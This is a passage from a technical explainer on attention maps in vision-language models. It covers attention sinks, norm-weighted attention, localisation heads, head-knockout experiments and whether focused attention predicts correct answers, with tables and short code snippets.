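|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, object present | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL, object absent | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4, object present | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 4, object absent | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The answers matched human gaze better than the attention maps in every case, even though Zhang had chosen the layers for the maps by how well they matched human gaze on 54 other photographs, and had processed the weights heavily. For the search maps, he took the row for the object's name, subtracted the average attention from the rest of the prompt, and set negative results to zero. He then gave more influence to heads that concentrated on a few places, cut off the highest 1 per cent of values, blanked two corners that act as attention sinks,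 and smoothed the result.

The weights did carry some information. When Qwen3-VL searched for an object that was present, its attention map had a correlation of 0.53 with the gaze of people searching and 0.13 with the gaze of people memorising the scene. The comparison with the answers is uneven because Zhang took the weights from one pass over the prompt, before the model had written anything, while the answers came after the model had generated text, including a long chain of reasoning in Qwen3-VL's case. The attention rows that produced the coordinates might have matched human gaze better.

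In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues tracked the eyes of people answering questions about charts and found that here, too, LVLMs' attention often diverged from human gaze.

### Why a human-like map may not be faithful

Researchers record human gaze without running the model, so the human map doesn't depend on what the model computes. Matching that map makes an explanation plausible, but a faithful map has to change when the model uses different evidence. For one of Shen's photographs, the question is what type of court a tennis player is on. People concentrated on the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered that it was a clay court. If GLIMPSE correctly identified the evidence the model used, its map was faithful but scored lower because it didn't match human gaze.

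The opposite can happen when the model is wrong. Shen also asked the model which sex uses a restroom that contained urinals. It answered both, and the map was bright over the sinks. A map that was bright over the urinals would have looked more like human attention, but it would have hidden a likely reason for the mistake. Selecting heads or settings by how well their maps match human gaze makes it more likely that a map will hide the reason for an error, because it favours maps that look sensible even when the model's reasoning was not.

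The human maps in Shen's comparison had the best deletion and insertion scores, although they contain no information about the model's weights. They did well because people know where the answer to a question is usually found, and covering that area hides it from the model too. A map can therefore have a good deletion score even if the method that produced it didn't trace the model's computation correctly.

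### Do heat maps help people judge answers?

The most direct evidence comes from an older paper, *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), which tested how well people could predict whether a model would answer a question about an image correctly. They were right 57.18 per cent of the time without attention maps and 56.87 per cent with them, while guessing would give 50 per cent. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map pointed to a relevant part of the image. Adding a second map of regions likely to cause errors made the attention maps more helpful, especially when the attention was in the right place but the answer was wrong. The models tested were much weaker than current LVLMs, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

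*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a newer study in which 200 participants looked at heat maps for photographs containing at least two different objects. They said which object the model was focusing on and how confident they were. The study measures whether people can read a heat map, but not whether the map helps them notice a wrong answer.

As of October 2026, no controlled study appears to have tested whether attention maps help people judge a current LVLM's answers. A useful study would need to include many wrong answers whose maps fall on the right object, because the 2021 results suggest that maps are most likely to mislead people in those cases.

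## High attention on patches that do not matter

In many attention maps, a few patches stay bright whichever word the user selects. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines these patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one photograph, the same irrelevant patches were bright for "knife" and for "cup". Such patches are attention sinks, which are tokens that receive high attention whatever the question and whose removal barely changes the output. A viewer can't distinguish them by eye from patches that the model used.

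### Why the softmax invites sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it. Suppose a head responds to colours and the model is processing a comma. If all 600 tokens in the prompt have a scaled score of 0, each gets 1/600 of the weight, and the head adds the average of 600 unrelated values to the comma's vector.

A sink prevents this. If one token has a score of 10 instead, it gets 97 per cent of the weight. If its value vector is also close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about 3 per cent of its previous size. When a relevant token has a score of 12, it gets 88 per cent of the weight and the sink gets 12 per cent. The head can therefore add almost nothing by default and still respond to a match. In text models the sink is often the first token of the prompt, which every later token can attend to.

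### A large weight on a short vector

A large weight contributes little if the value vector is short. The table compares a sink with a patch from the man's shirt.

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 7% |
| Shirt patch | 0.2 | 5 | 1.00 | 93% |

A raw attention map would make the sink four times as bright as the shirt, although the shirt contributes 12.5 times as much. Norm-weighted attention corrects this by drawing the fourth column instead of the second. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed it for text models in 2020. In full, the contribution of token j is

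cⱼ = ‖αⱼ vⱼ W_O‖

Here αⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the value vector, and W_O is the matrix that converts the head's output into what the head adds to the token's vector. The bars stand for the length, or norm, of the result.

The correction takes little storage, because a program needs only one length per image token, head and layer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that is 1.2 MB per image at half precision.

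### Finding sinks without looking at attention

Kang and colleagues found that sinks have a few extremely large entries in their hidden states. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, these are entries 1415 and 2533. The first token of the prompt has its extreme values in the same two places, and so does the text model from which LLaVA-1.5 was built. Other models have different entries, such as 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B. The score for a hidden state x is

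φ(x) = max(|x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃|) / √(mean of all squared entries)

If all the entries had the same size, φ would be 1. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if φ is at least 20, so a single entry accounts for at least about a tenth of the vector's squared length. They set this threshold after plotting φ against attention for 100 questions. The high-attention tokens fell into two clearly separate groups, one with low φ and one with high φ.

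The large values appear in layer 2 and persist to the end. The code below finds the sinks at the input of one layer if the user also passed `output_hidden_states=True` to `generate()`.

```python
h = out.hidden_states[0][layer][0, image_columns].float()
phi = h[:, [1415, 2533]].abs().amax(-1) / h.pow(2).mean(-1).sqrt()
sinks = phi >= 20
```

In photographs from Pascal-VOC, 90.5 per cent of sinks lie in the background, outside any labelled object, compared with 82.9 per cent of all image tokens. In MS-COCO, the figures are 93.7 and 90.5 per cent. Sinks are only slightly more likely than image tokens overall to be in the background, so position is a poor way to detect them.

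### Masking sinks and random tokens

Kang and colleagues tested whether the sinks matter by using attention knockout on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. When they blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks in every layer, LLaVA-1.5-7B performed almost as well as before. When they blocked the same number of random image tokens instead, performance dropped substantially. They reported these results in a chart without exact figures. Norm-weighted attention also showed that sinks contributed much less to the text tokens than the average image token did.

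The random knockout affects more image tokens than the sink knockout, because the researchers drew new random tokens in each layer, while sinks mostly stay in place. With eight tokens per layer, a random knockout would affect about 208 of the 576 image tokens in at least one of the 32 layers. This inconsistency, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge, weakens the contrast with random tokens, but not the finding that knocking out the sinks hardly affects the model.

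### Moving the attention elsewhere

If sinks contribute nothing, their attention might be more useful on the rest of the image. Kang and colleagues tested this with Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), which changes the weights while the model runs:

1. Ignore heads with less than 0.2 of their weight on the image.
2. Of the remaining heads, keep those that put most of their image attention on tokens other than sinks. The required proportion was 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the type of task.
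3. In these heads, take 60 per cent of the weight on every sink, including text tokens, and divide it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

Suppose a head assigns 0.50 of its attention to the first token of the prompt, 0.05 to a sink patch in the sky, 0.30 to the shirt, 0.05 to the wall and 0.10 to other text. VAR moves 0.33 from the two sinks, the first token and the sky patch, to the shirt and the wall. The shirt rises to 0.58 and the wall to 0.10.

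The table shows some of the scores before and after. Higher is better on all of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GQA, questions about scenes | 62.0 → 63.5 | 64.5 → 64.7 |
| VizWiz, questions from blind people | 50.0 → 53.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 |
| MM-Vet, mixed skills | 31.1 → 33.7 | 63.2 → 63.5 |
| POPE, accuracy | 84.8 → 85.9 | 87.5 → 88.2 |
| MMVP, image pairs that CLIP confuses | 3.3 → 9.3 | 52.1 → 55.6 |

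The gains are consistent but mostly small, and the researchers chose their settings using a tenth of the questions from some of the same benchmarks. When they applied VAR to every head, LLaVA's scores on POPE, MME and MM-Vet all fell to 0 because the model could no longer produce a usable answer. So in many heads, the weight on sinks keeps the other contributions small, and moving it makes them far too large.

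### Sinks in newer models

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for sinks in ten LVLMs using V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the average attention per image token and lay outside the object the question was about. The number of sinks and their share of attention come from the layer where sinks were strongest. The last column, measured separately and not at that layer, shows how often the brightest token fell on the object before and after the researchers removed the sinks.

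| Model | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of image attention | Brightest token on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9 | 66% | 0% → 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.7 | 12% | 28% → 23% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5 | 24% | 0% → 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.0 | 76% | 0% → 16% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.4 | 63% | 1% → 0% |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four of the 3,300 image tokens received two-thirds of the attention given to the image. These tokens, called attention sinks, were largely the same whatever the user asked. When a generic prompt replaced the question, the old and new sets of sinks had an overlap of 0.73 to 0.92, where 1 means identical sets.

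Large hidden-state values did not identify the sinks in Gemma-4. Comparing keys identified them in all seven models with strong sinks. Once the average image key is subtracted, a sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink, which is usually the first token. This similarity may also explain why sinks draw so much attention. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, in the four models they edited, those tokens received 91 to 97 per cent of the image's attention.

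Removing a sink meant deleting the part of its key that pointed in this direction and leaving its value unchanged. In the four models with strong sinks and ordinary causal attention, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The freed attention went back to the text sink. The object became the brightest spot without gaining attention, because nothing brighter remained. Forcing the freed attention onto the image raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times but did not improve accuracy. These results make it doubtful that VAR's gains would carry over to these models.

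Gemma-4 is an exception because the model uses the contents of the image tokens that look like sinks on its attention map. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, so the question tokens often can't reach the text sink and attend to a few image tokens instead. The value vectors of these image tokens have ordinary lengths and dominate the output of those layers. Removing these tokens changed the model's predictions without cleaning up the map.

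Cleaning an attention map can make it much more useful. Zhang and colleagues used maps from the middle layers to choose a region to enlarge while the model was reasoning. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the region chosen from the raw map missed the object 78 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the cleaned map.

### How much attention reaches the image

Sinks in the text also limit how much attention the image can get. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured this in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-prompt pairs in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, the paper that introduced FastV. Image tokens made up 64 per cent of the input, but from layer 3 onwards the system prompt received 85 per cent of the attention. An average system token received 472 times as much attention as an average image token. FastV therefore discards image tokens with low attention. Discarding half of the image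 tokens after layer 2 did not lower the average score of LLaVA-1.5-13B.

The image also receives a small share of the attention in newer models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the first token took 74 per cent of the question's attention, which leaves at most 26 per cent for the image. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) measured the attention row that produces the first answer token, averaged over all heads and layers, for 100 questions about text in photographs. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the image received 4.1 per cent in a 7B Qwen2.5 model and 5.1 per cent in a 2B Qwen3 model. An image of 1,000 tokens would make up only about 3 per cent of such a prompt, so it would receive less than this if attention were spread evenly.

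The fall in attention to the image in deep layers is less uniform than FastV's results suggest. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) measured the strongest attention to any image token across the heads of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, and found that it peaked in the middle layers and was weak in early and late ones. The fall also depends on the task. According to *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), attention to the image declines with depth on questions about 3D scenes but stays high when the model has to read text. For models that also generate images, *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) reports a sharp drop when the model answers questions but none when it generates an image.

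An image that receives a small share of the attention can still have a large influence on the output, because its value vectors may have large norms and some of its information may arrive indirectly, through the question tokens.

### When the system prompt holds the attention

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) tests whether attention on the system prompt causes errors. LLaVA-1.5-7B tends to answer "yes" to yes/no questions regardless of the image. Chan, Suresh and colleagues set the model's attention weights on everything before the image to 0 in layers 25 to 32, and divided the freed attention between the image and the question in proportion to their existing weights.

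| Benchmark | Correct answer is "yes" | Model answers "yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42% | 90% → 60% | 45.6% → 53.3% |
| Winoground | 50% | 95% → 75% | 53.4% → 57.9% |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 86% → 67% | 60.2% → 66.0% |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92% → 86% | 57.5% → 62.8% |
| BEAF | 34% | 45% → 33% | 83.7% → 88.4% |
| MME | 50% | 42% → 29% | 79.0% → 72.8% |

Setting the system weights to 0 without redistributing them barely changed accuracy on HallusionBench, from 45.6 to 45.7 per cent, so the system tokens' values contribute little to answering these questions. Redistribution matters because it increases all the other weights. If the system prompt held 70 per cent of the attention, redistributing it would more than triple the remaining weights.

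Giving all the freed attention to the question also raised accuracy on HallusionBench, to 58.0 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent when the image received it. Low attention to the image therefore does not fully explain these errors.

Chan and colleagues think attention to the system prompt makes the model rely on a coarse impression of the image and question, which is enough for many MME questions but not for the others. A simpler possibility is that the intervention pushes the model towards answering "no". This would help wherever the model says "yes" too often and hurt on MME, where it already said "yes" too rarely. It would also explain why accuracy on NaturalBench questions with options A and B barely moved, from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. The effect was also inconsistent in LLaVA-1.5-13B and never exceeded 0.5 per cent in Qwen2-VL-7B.

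### What a display should do about sinks

One remedy is to average the maps for several other questions about the same photograph and subtract this baseline from the map for "yellow". A sink with a weight of 0.30 in both disappears. If the shirt has 0.06 for "yellow" and 0.01 in the baseline, 0.05 remains. The subtraction also reduces other fixed patterns, such as the bias towards the image border that researchers found with Self-Saliency. In LLaVA-1.5 the extra questions take little extra computation, because the program can reuse the image's part of the KV cache.

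The baseline can also remove real evidence. If the man fills the photograph and most of the other questions are about him, the shirt may have 0.05 in the baseline, leaving only 0.01. The other questions should therefore be about different parts of the photograph.

Masking the sinks is simpler, but it hides anything the model used there, such as an object under a sink or the image tokens that Gemma-4 relies on. It can also make weak attention look strong. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the sinks at the layer where they are strongest leaves a third of the image's attention, which a program would then rescale to full brightness. It is better to mark the masked cells with an outline or hatching than to colour them like patches with no attention.

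Weighting by value norm needs no threshold and no other questions. It keeps a high-attention token visible if its value vector has a large norm, so it suits Gemma-4 better than masking. But it may not remove every sink. In the four models with strong sinks and ordinary causal attention, Zhang and colleagues found that sinks held 29 to 77 per cent of the image's attention and supplied 3 to 16 per cent of the attention output. Even 3 per cent, split evenly among four of 3,300 tokens, gives each about 25 times the average share.

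Norms also do not capture direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, yet both patches look bright, and a long vector may not affect the word "yellow" at all. A norm-weighted map also does not show how a sink limits the other contributions by taking up weight, although the experiments with VAR and the system prompt suggest that this can affect the answer.

A norm-weighted map with the sinks outlined is probably the best default, as long as the raw map and the image's total share of attention are also available. Using middle layers, or heads that follow the named object, avoids many of the sinks.

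## Attention heads that locate the object named in the question

A localisation head is a head whose attention falls on the object named in the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average over all heads mostly shows scattered bright patches, but a few heads consistently highlight the named object. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found such heads in ten LVLMs. Using three heads per model, they located objects about as accurately as some models trained for the task. This result is the strongest case for attention maps, because it shows that the weights contain precise information about where objects are.

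### Two criteria for choosing the heads

Kang and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 examples from RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs paired with phrases that each describe one object. For every head, they took the attention row of the last text token in the input, because by that position the model has processed the whole phrase. The maps therefore come from prefill, before the model generates any text.

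One criterion is the share of attention on the image, the sum of the row's weights on the image tokens. Most heads have a low share. Kang and colleagues sorted the heads by their average share and put the threshold where the resulting curve bends most sharply, at 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The other criterion is spatial concentration. The program marks every cell of the map that is above the map's mean and groups marked cells that touch, including at the corners. If P(C) is the fraction of marked cells in group C, the spatial entropy is

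H = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

A map with 40 marked cells in one group has an entropy of 0. If the 40 cells form groups of 20, 10 and 10, the entropy is 1.04. The function below calculates the entropy of one 24×24 map.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.ndimage import label

def spatial_entropy(m):
    groups, n = label(m > m.mean(), structure=np.ones((3, 3)))
    sizes = np.bincount(groups.ravel())[1:]
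    p = sizes / sizes.sum()
    return -(p * np.log(p)).sum()
```

For each example, Kang and colleagues selected the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that passed the attention threshold. They then ranked the heads by how often each was selected. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 came first and head 13 of the same layer came second.

The procedure mostly picked heads that concentrate on the right object, even though neither criterion uses the object's true position. When Kang and colleagues compared the heads' maps with the objects' true outlines, the heads selected most often also tended to have the maps that overlapped the objects best, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

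### From three maps to a box

To locate an object, the program smooths the maps of the three top-ranked heads, adds them together and marks the cells above the mean. It keeps the largest marked region and draws the smallest box that contains it. To produce a mask, it passes the box to SAM, a separate segmentation model, so the fine outline comes from SAM and not from the attention weights.

The table compares the results with those of other methods on the validation sets. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. The mask score is the total overlap between predicted and true masks across the dataset, as a percentage of their total combined area.

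| Method | Trained to locate objects | Boxes, RefCOCO | Boxes, RefCOCOg (longer phrases) | Masks, RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | No | 86.5 | 82.3 | 74.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | No | 87.2 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| Shikra-7B | Yes | 87.0 | 82.3 | – |
| CogVLM-17B | Yes | 92.8 | 89.8 | – |
| LISA-7B | Yes | – | – | 74.1 |
| PSALM | Yes | – | – | 83.6 |
| GroundVLP | No | 65.0 | 74.7 | – |
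| Ref-Diff | No | – | – | 35.2 |

The three heads match Shikra and LISA, although the best trained models score clearly higher. Even one head of LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 70.3 on masks. Using more than a few heads lowers the score, which falls to 65.4 with five.

"No" in the table means that this method needs no extra training. Kang and colleagues suspect that the LVLMs learned to locate objects partly from box coordinates in their original training data. Yet the models were very bad at writing coordinates themselves. On RefCOCOg, 2.9 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's own boxes were correct, compared with 82.3 per cent of the boxes drawn from its heads. Trouble with the answer format may explain some of this gap. Kang and colleagues also suggest that in ordinary text generation these heads may give "only indirect support". A program can therefore read from the weights a location that the model fails to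 put into its answer.

### Does the answer need the heads?

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested whether a model's answers depend on heads that attend to the right place. They built 12 lists of heads for Qwen3-VL-8B, comparable to Kang and colleagues' heads, which they didn't test. Each list had 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, ranked by how much attention each head gave to a known target region. The lists differed in the images (comics or photographs), the prompt ("Find the truck." or a question about the panel in a given position), and the rows from which they took the attention.

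Their necessity contrast score measures what happens when chosen heads can no longer attend to the image:

1. Show the model a photograph and ask which of four things is in it. Record the probability of the correct letter.
2. Block the chosen heads' attention to all image tokens, leaving the other heads alone, and record how far that probability falls.
3. Repeat both steps with a mismatched photograph that shows none of the four things.
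4. Subtract the fall for the mismatched photograph from the fall for the matched one.

For one of the best lists, blocking lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 on matched photographs and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 on mismatched ones. The score is therefore 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

The subtraction is meant to cancel the effect of general damage to the model, but it can't do this well because the model is already close to guessing when the photograph is mismatched, so damage can't lower its accuracy much further. Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge this and also tested sets of heads that should disrupt the model if blocking any large group were enough to do so. As a further check, they blocked each set's attention to text on questions the model could answer from the text alone.

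| Heads blocked | Number | Fall on matched photographs | Necessity contrast score | Fall on text questions, text blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of candidate heads | 100 | 0.112 | 0.125 | 0.645 |
| Heads with most attention on the first token, a sink | 100 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| Heads with most attention on text | 100 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.415 |
| Three whole layers | 96 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.232 |
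| Random heads | 200 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.718 |
| Random heads | 400 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.776 |

Blocking the random sets' text attention ruins the model's answers to the text questions, but the model hardly needs their attention to the image. The 100 heads with the most overall attention on the image scored −0.002, so Kang and colleagues' first criterion, a large share of attention on the image, does not by itself identify the heads the model needs to answer.

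Even with all 100 candidate heads cut off from the image, the model still gave the correct letter an average probability of 0.883.

### The rows used to find the heads

The most important choice was which rows to take the attention from. The table gives the necessity contrast scores for four lists made from photographs, with the heads chosen separately for each model.

| Prompt and rows used to choose the heads | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
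|---|---|---|---|
| Panel position, last prompt token | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.002 |
| Panel position, question tokens | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.001 |
| Named object, last prompt token | −0.002 | −0.004 | 0.024 |
| Named object, question tokens | 0.125 | 0.054 | 0.029 |

Only the list based on a named object and the question tokens beat all 20 of its random sets in all three models. Kang and colleagues used the last text token, which is closest to the third row, so their heads might also be unnecessary in the Qwen3-VL models. This is only a guess, because their method also requires concentrated maps and keeps three heads instead of 100. The last token is informative in at least one model, Qwen3.5-9B, where a list chosen from that position scored 0.223, about as high as the others.

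Kadir and Sonntag also blocked the best list of heads for Qwen3-VL-8B in only some rows. Blocking these heads in the rows of the question and answer options gave a score of 0.140, while blocking them in the last row, which produces the answer letter, gave 0.000. This supports the indirect route through the question tokens that Neo and colleagues' experiments suggested. A head can therefore be bright over the shirt in the row that produces "yellow" even if its attention in that row doesn't affect the word.

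The result depends on the task. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the coordinates of a box, and identified the most important heads by measuring attention from the answer tokens. Writing a box takes many tokens, so the model has more chances to read from the image while it answers. Removing the entire output of the top 20 heads, including anything they had read from text, lowered accuracy on RefCOCO from 86.2 to 7.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 93.6 to 8.8 per cent in InternVL3-8B. The models still wrote valid boxes, but in the wrong places.

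Park and colleagues also removed the localisation heads selected with Kang and colleagues' method. In all four models they compared, this did less harm than removing the heads they had identified themselves.

### Why one random control is not enough

Removing any attention heads could lower accuracy, so researchers compare the drop from removing the selected heads with the drop from removing random ones. This comparison can be misleading in several ways.

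A single set of random heads may perform unusually well or badly. Kadir and Sonntag show this with a steering test, in which they force chosen heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four and measure how far the answer follows. One of their best lists of heads scored 0.148, and comparable random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing the list with only one of them could have made it look much better or much worse than random heads. Kadir and Sonntag point out that *Gaze Heads* (2026), which reports that answers follow heads steered towards a comic panel, used only one random set for comparison, made up of 100 heads from layers 20 to 35.

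They make the same criticism of Park and colleagues, but it matters less there because random sets vary much less under blocking than under steering. Under blocking, 250 random sets had a standard deviation of only 0.007, so a fall from 86 to 8 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance. The steering result may also depend on the extreme strength that Kadir and Sonntag used. In a small trial with weaker steering, two of their lists scored 0.87 and 0.79, well above all five random sets.

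Random heads should also come from the same layers as the candidate heads. If the candidates are all in the middle layers and the random heads come from any layer, the comparison may only show that middle layers matter more. Kadir and Sonntag therefore match the number of heads in each layer.

The number of random sets limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which a list gets by beating all of them. That looks significant for a single list, but after correcting for 12 lists, the best one needs a p-value of about 0.004, which requires around 240 random sets. Kadir and Sonntag ran 250 for two lists based on named objects and question tokens, and both passed. The other ten had only 20 each, so none could have passed.

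Visual heads can also appear unnecessary because the model can answer the questions from the text alone. In one test built from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 82.5 per cent of 40 questions correctly with the images and 85 per cent with a blank grey image instead.

### How a head can find the object without being needed

Suppose three heads each copy the shirt's colour to the position that produces the answer. Each adds 2 to the score of "yellow", and the only other candidate, "green", has a score of 1.

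| Heads still working | Score of "yellow" | Probability of "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Each of the three heads would give an accurate map of the shirt, but blocking any one of them would hardly change the answer. A head could also find the shirt and pass on nothing useful about its colour. Its map would look just as good, but blocking it would have no effect even if every other head were blocked too.

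Real models show the same pattern of small losses followed by a large drop. Park and colleagues measured 91.3 per cent accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B with all heads in place. Accuracy fell to 91.0 per cent with the top head removed, 90.4 per cent with the top three removed, 84.1 per cent with the top five, 33.4 per cent with the top ten and 20.4 per cent with the top 20. Removing 20 random heads left it at 91.1 per cent.

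Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, found similar redundancy when LLaVA-1.5-7B named the main object in a photograph. They cut one head at a time off from the image by replacing its image keys and values with averages. In 80 per cent of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the change in the answer's score. They then blocked many groups of heads and fitted a linear model to estimate what each head contributed. Heads with high attention on the image did not necessarily contribute more. Across the models they tested, far fewer heads were needed to produce the answer than to account for every way of producing it, which suggests that many heads duplicate one another.

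Redundancy also varies with the task. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) removed the top vision heads of an LVLM and had another model judge the output. Removing 20 heads lowered the share of accurate captions from 83 to 66 per cent, but the share of correct answers to questions stayed at 68 per cent.

Attention scores can also miss heads that do something other than read the image, so an attention map can show where a model reads without showing how it chose that place. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examined how a model reads a series of pictures in order and compared the heads involved with the list published in *Gaze Heads*. The list's top 100 included 23 of the 32 heads that read the current picture, but only 3 of 18 heads involved in other steps, such as working out which picture comes next, which is about as many as expected by chance.

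### Picking the head with the best-looking map

As with LVLM-Interpret, a user who browses LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads will find some that peak on the shirt by chance. Far fewer would also find the named object in other photographs. The table assumes that each object covers a fifth of its image and that each head's brightest patch falls at random:

| Photographs in which the head must find the object | Heads expected by chance |
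|---|---|
| 1 | 205 |
| 2 | 41 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 |

Attention heads don't peak at random, and one that always peaks in the centre of the image will seem to locate any object that is there, so the objects should be in different places across the test images. It also helps to ask about two objects in the same photograph, such as a cup and a knife. When the question changes from the cup to the knife, the peak of a localisation head should move to the knife, but the peak of a head that responds to whatever stands out will stay where it is.

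Kang and colleagues compared choosing heads in advance with choosing them separately for each photograph. With LLaVA-1.5-13B on RefCOCO, three heads chosen in advance gave 87.2 per cent correct boxes. Applying the same two criteria to each photograph and taking the three best maps gave only 67.4 per cent, because a neat map may be centred on the wrong object. A user who knows where the shirt is can avoid that mistake, but only by picking the map that matches what they already believe.

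Browsing through heads for a map that fits is most misleading when the model is wrong. LLaVA-1.5-13B failed when asked for the third banana from the right. The map from one of its localisation heads covered both the third and fourth bananas, which suggests a reason for the mistake. A user who kept browsing might find another head that covered only the third banana and conclude that the model had located it correctly.

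Choosing the heads on other photographs avoids this and can be quick, since Park and colleagues recovered nearly the same top 20 from 5 to 10 labelled examples as from 200. The examples should use the same kind of row as the final map. Kadir and Sonntag found that the two halves of their data shared at least 96 of the top 100 heads, but lists chosen from different rows typically shared only about half. Heads chosen from the last prompt token's row may therefore work poorly for a map of the word "yellow".

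An attention knockout can then test whether the answer depends on the chosen localisation heads. If blocking one head changes nothing, the others may have supplied the same information, so the test should also block them all as a group.

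## Does focused attention mean a correct answer?

A viewer is likely to trust an answer more when its map is sharp and bright over the right object. Participants in the 2021 study of attention maps did trust such answers more, but this didn't help them predict which answers were correct. For a map to be a useful sign of reliability, attention must affect the answer, and the maps of correct answers must look different from the maps of wrong ones.

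Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, call the belief the Attention-Confidence Assumption and tested it with the VLM Reliability Probe, a set of measurements on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report the same study with a few different figures. The main test used 3,090 samples: 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, 90 open-ended questions from LLaVA-Bench, and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations that the researchers wrote.

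### Two measures of focus

For each layer, Mann and colleagues averaged the attention on the image over all heads and all answer tokens, then rescaled it to sum to 1. They measured how widely the resulting map spreads with its entropy:

H = −Σ mₛ ln mₛ

Here mₛ is patch s's share of the attention. A map spread evenly over 25 patches has an entropy of ln 25, or 3.22, and one spread evenly over all 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5 has 6.36. Unlike the spatial entropy used to find localisation heads, this measure ignores where the patches are.

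The other measure, the cluster count, does use position. The program keeps the brightest patches, which together hold up to 30 per cent of the attention, and counts the separate groups they form. It then subtracts 1, so a map with one group scores 0.

Attention was not detectably more focused for correct answers, which would have shown up as a lower cluster count and lower entropy. The cluster count had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness (95 per cent interval −0.034 to 0.036), and entropy had a correlation of −0.012 (−0.047 to 0.024). Even a correlation of −0.047, the most negative value in either interval, would account for only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in correctness.

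Mann and colleagues also looked at individual answers from LLaVA. In about 15 per cent of the wrong answers, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In one case, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. About 22 per cent of the correct answers had scattered attention, mostly when the question was about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

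The scene questions are unlikely to be hiding an effect of focus on questions about objects. POPE asks only whether an object is present, and the two measures had an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505 on it in the three models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A sharp map may be a sink

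Neither measure shows whether the bright area is on the right object. Suppose one attention sink has 60 per cent of the attention in a map and the rest is spread evenly over the other 575 patches. The entropy is 3.21, almost the same as for a map with its attention spread evenly over 25 patches of the man's shirt. The averages include every head, so sinks probably had a large effect on them.

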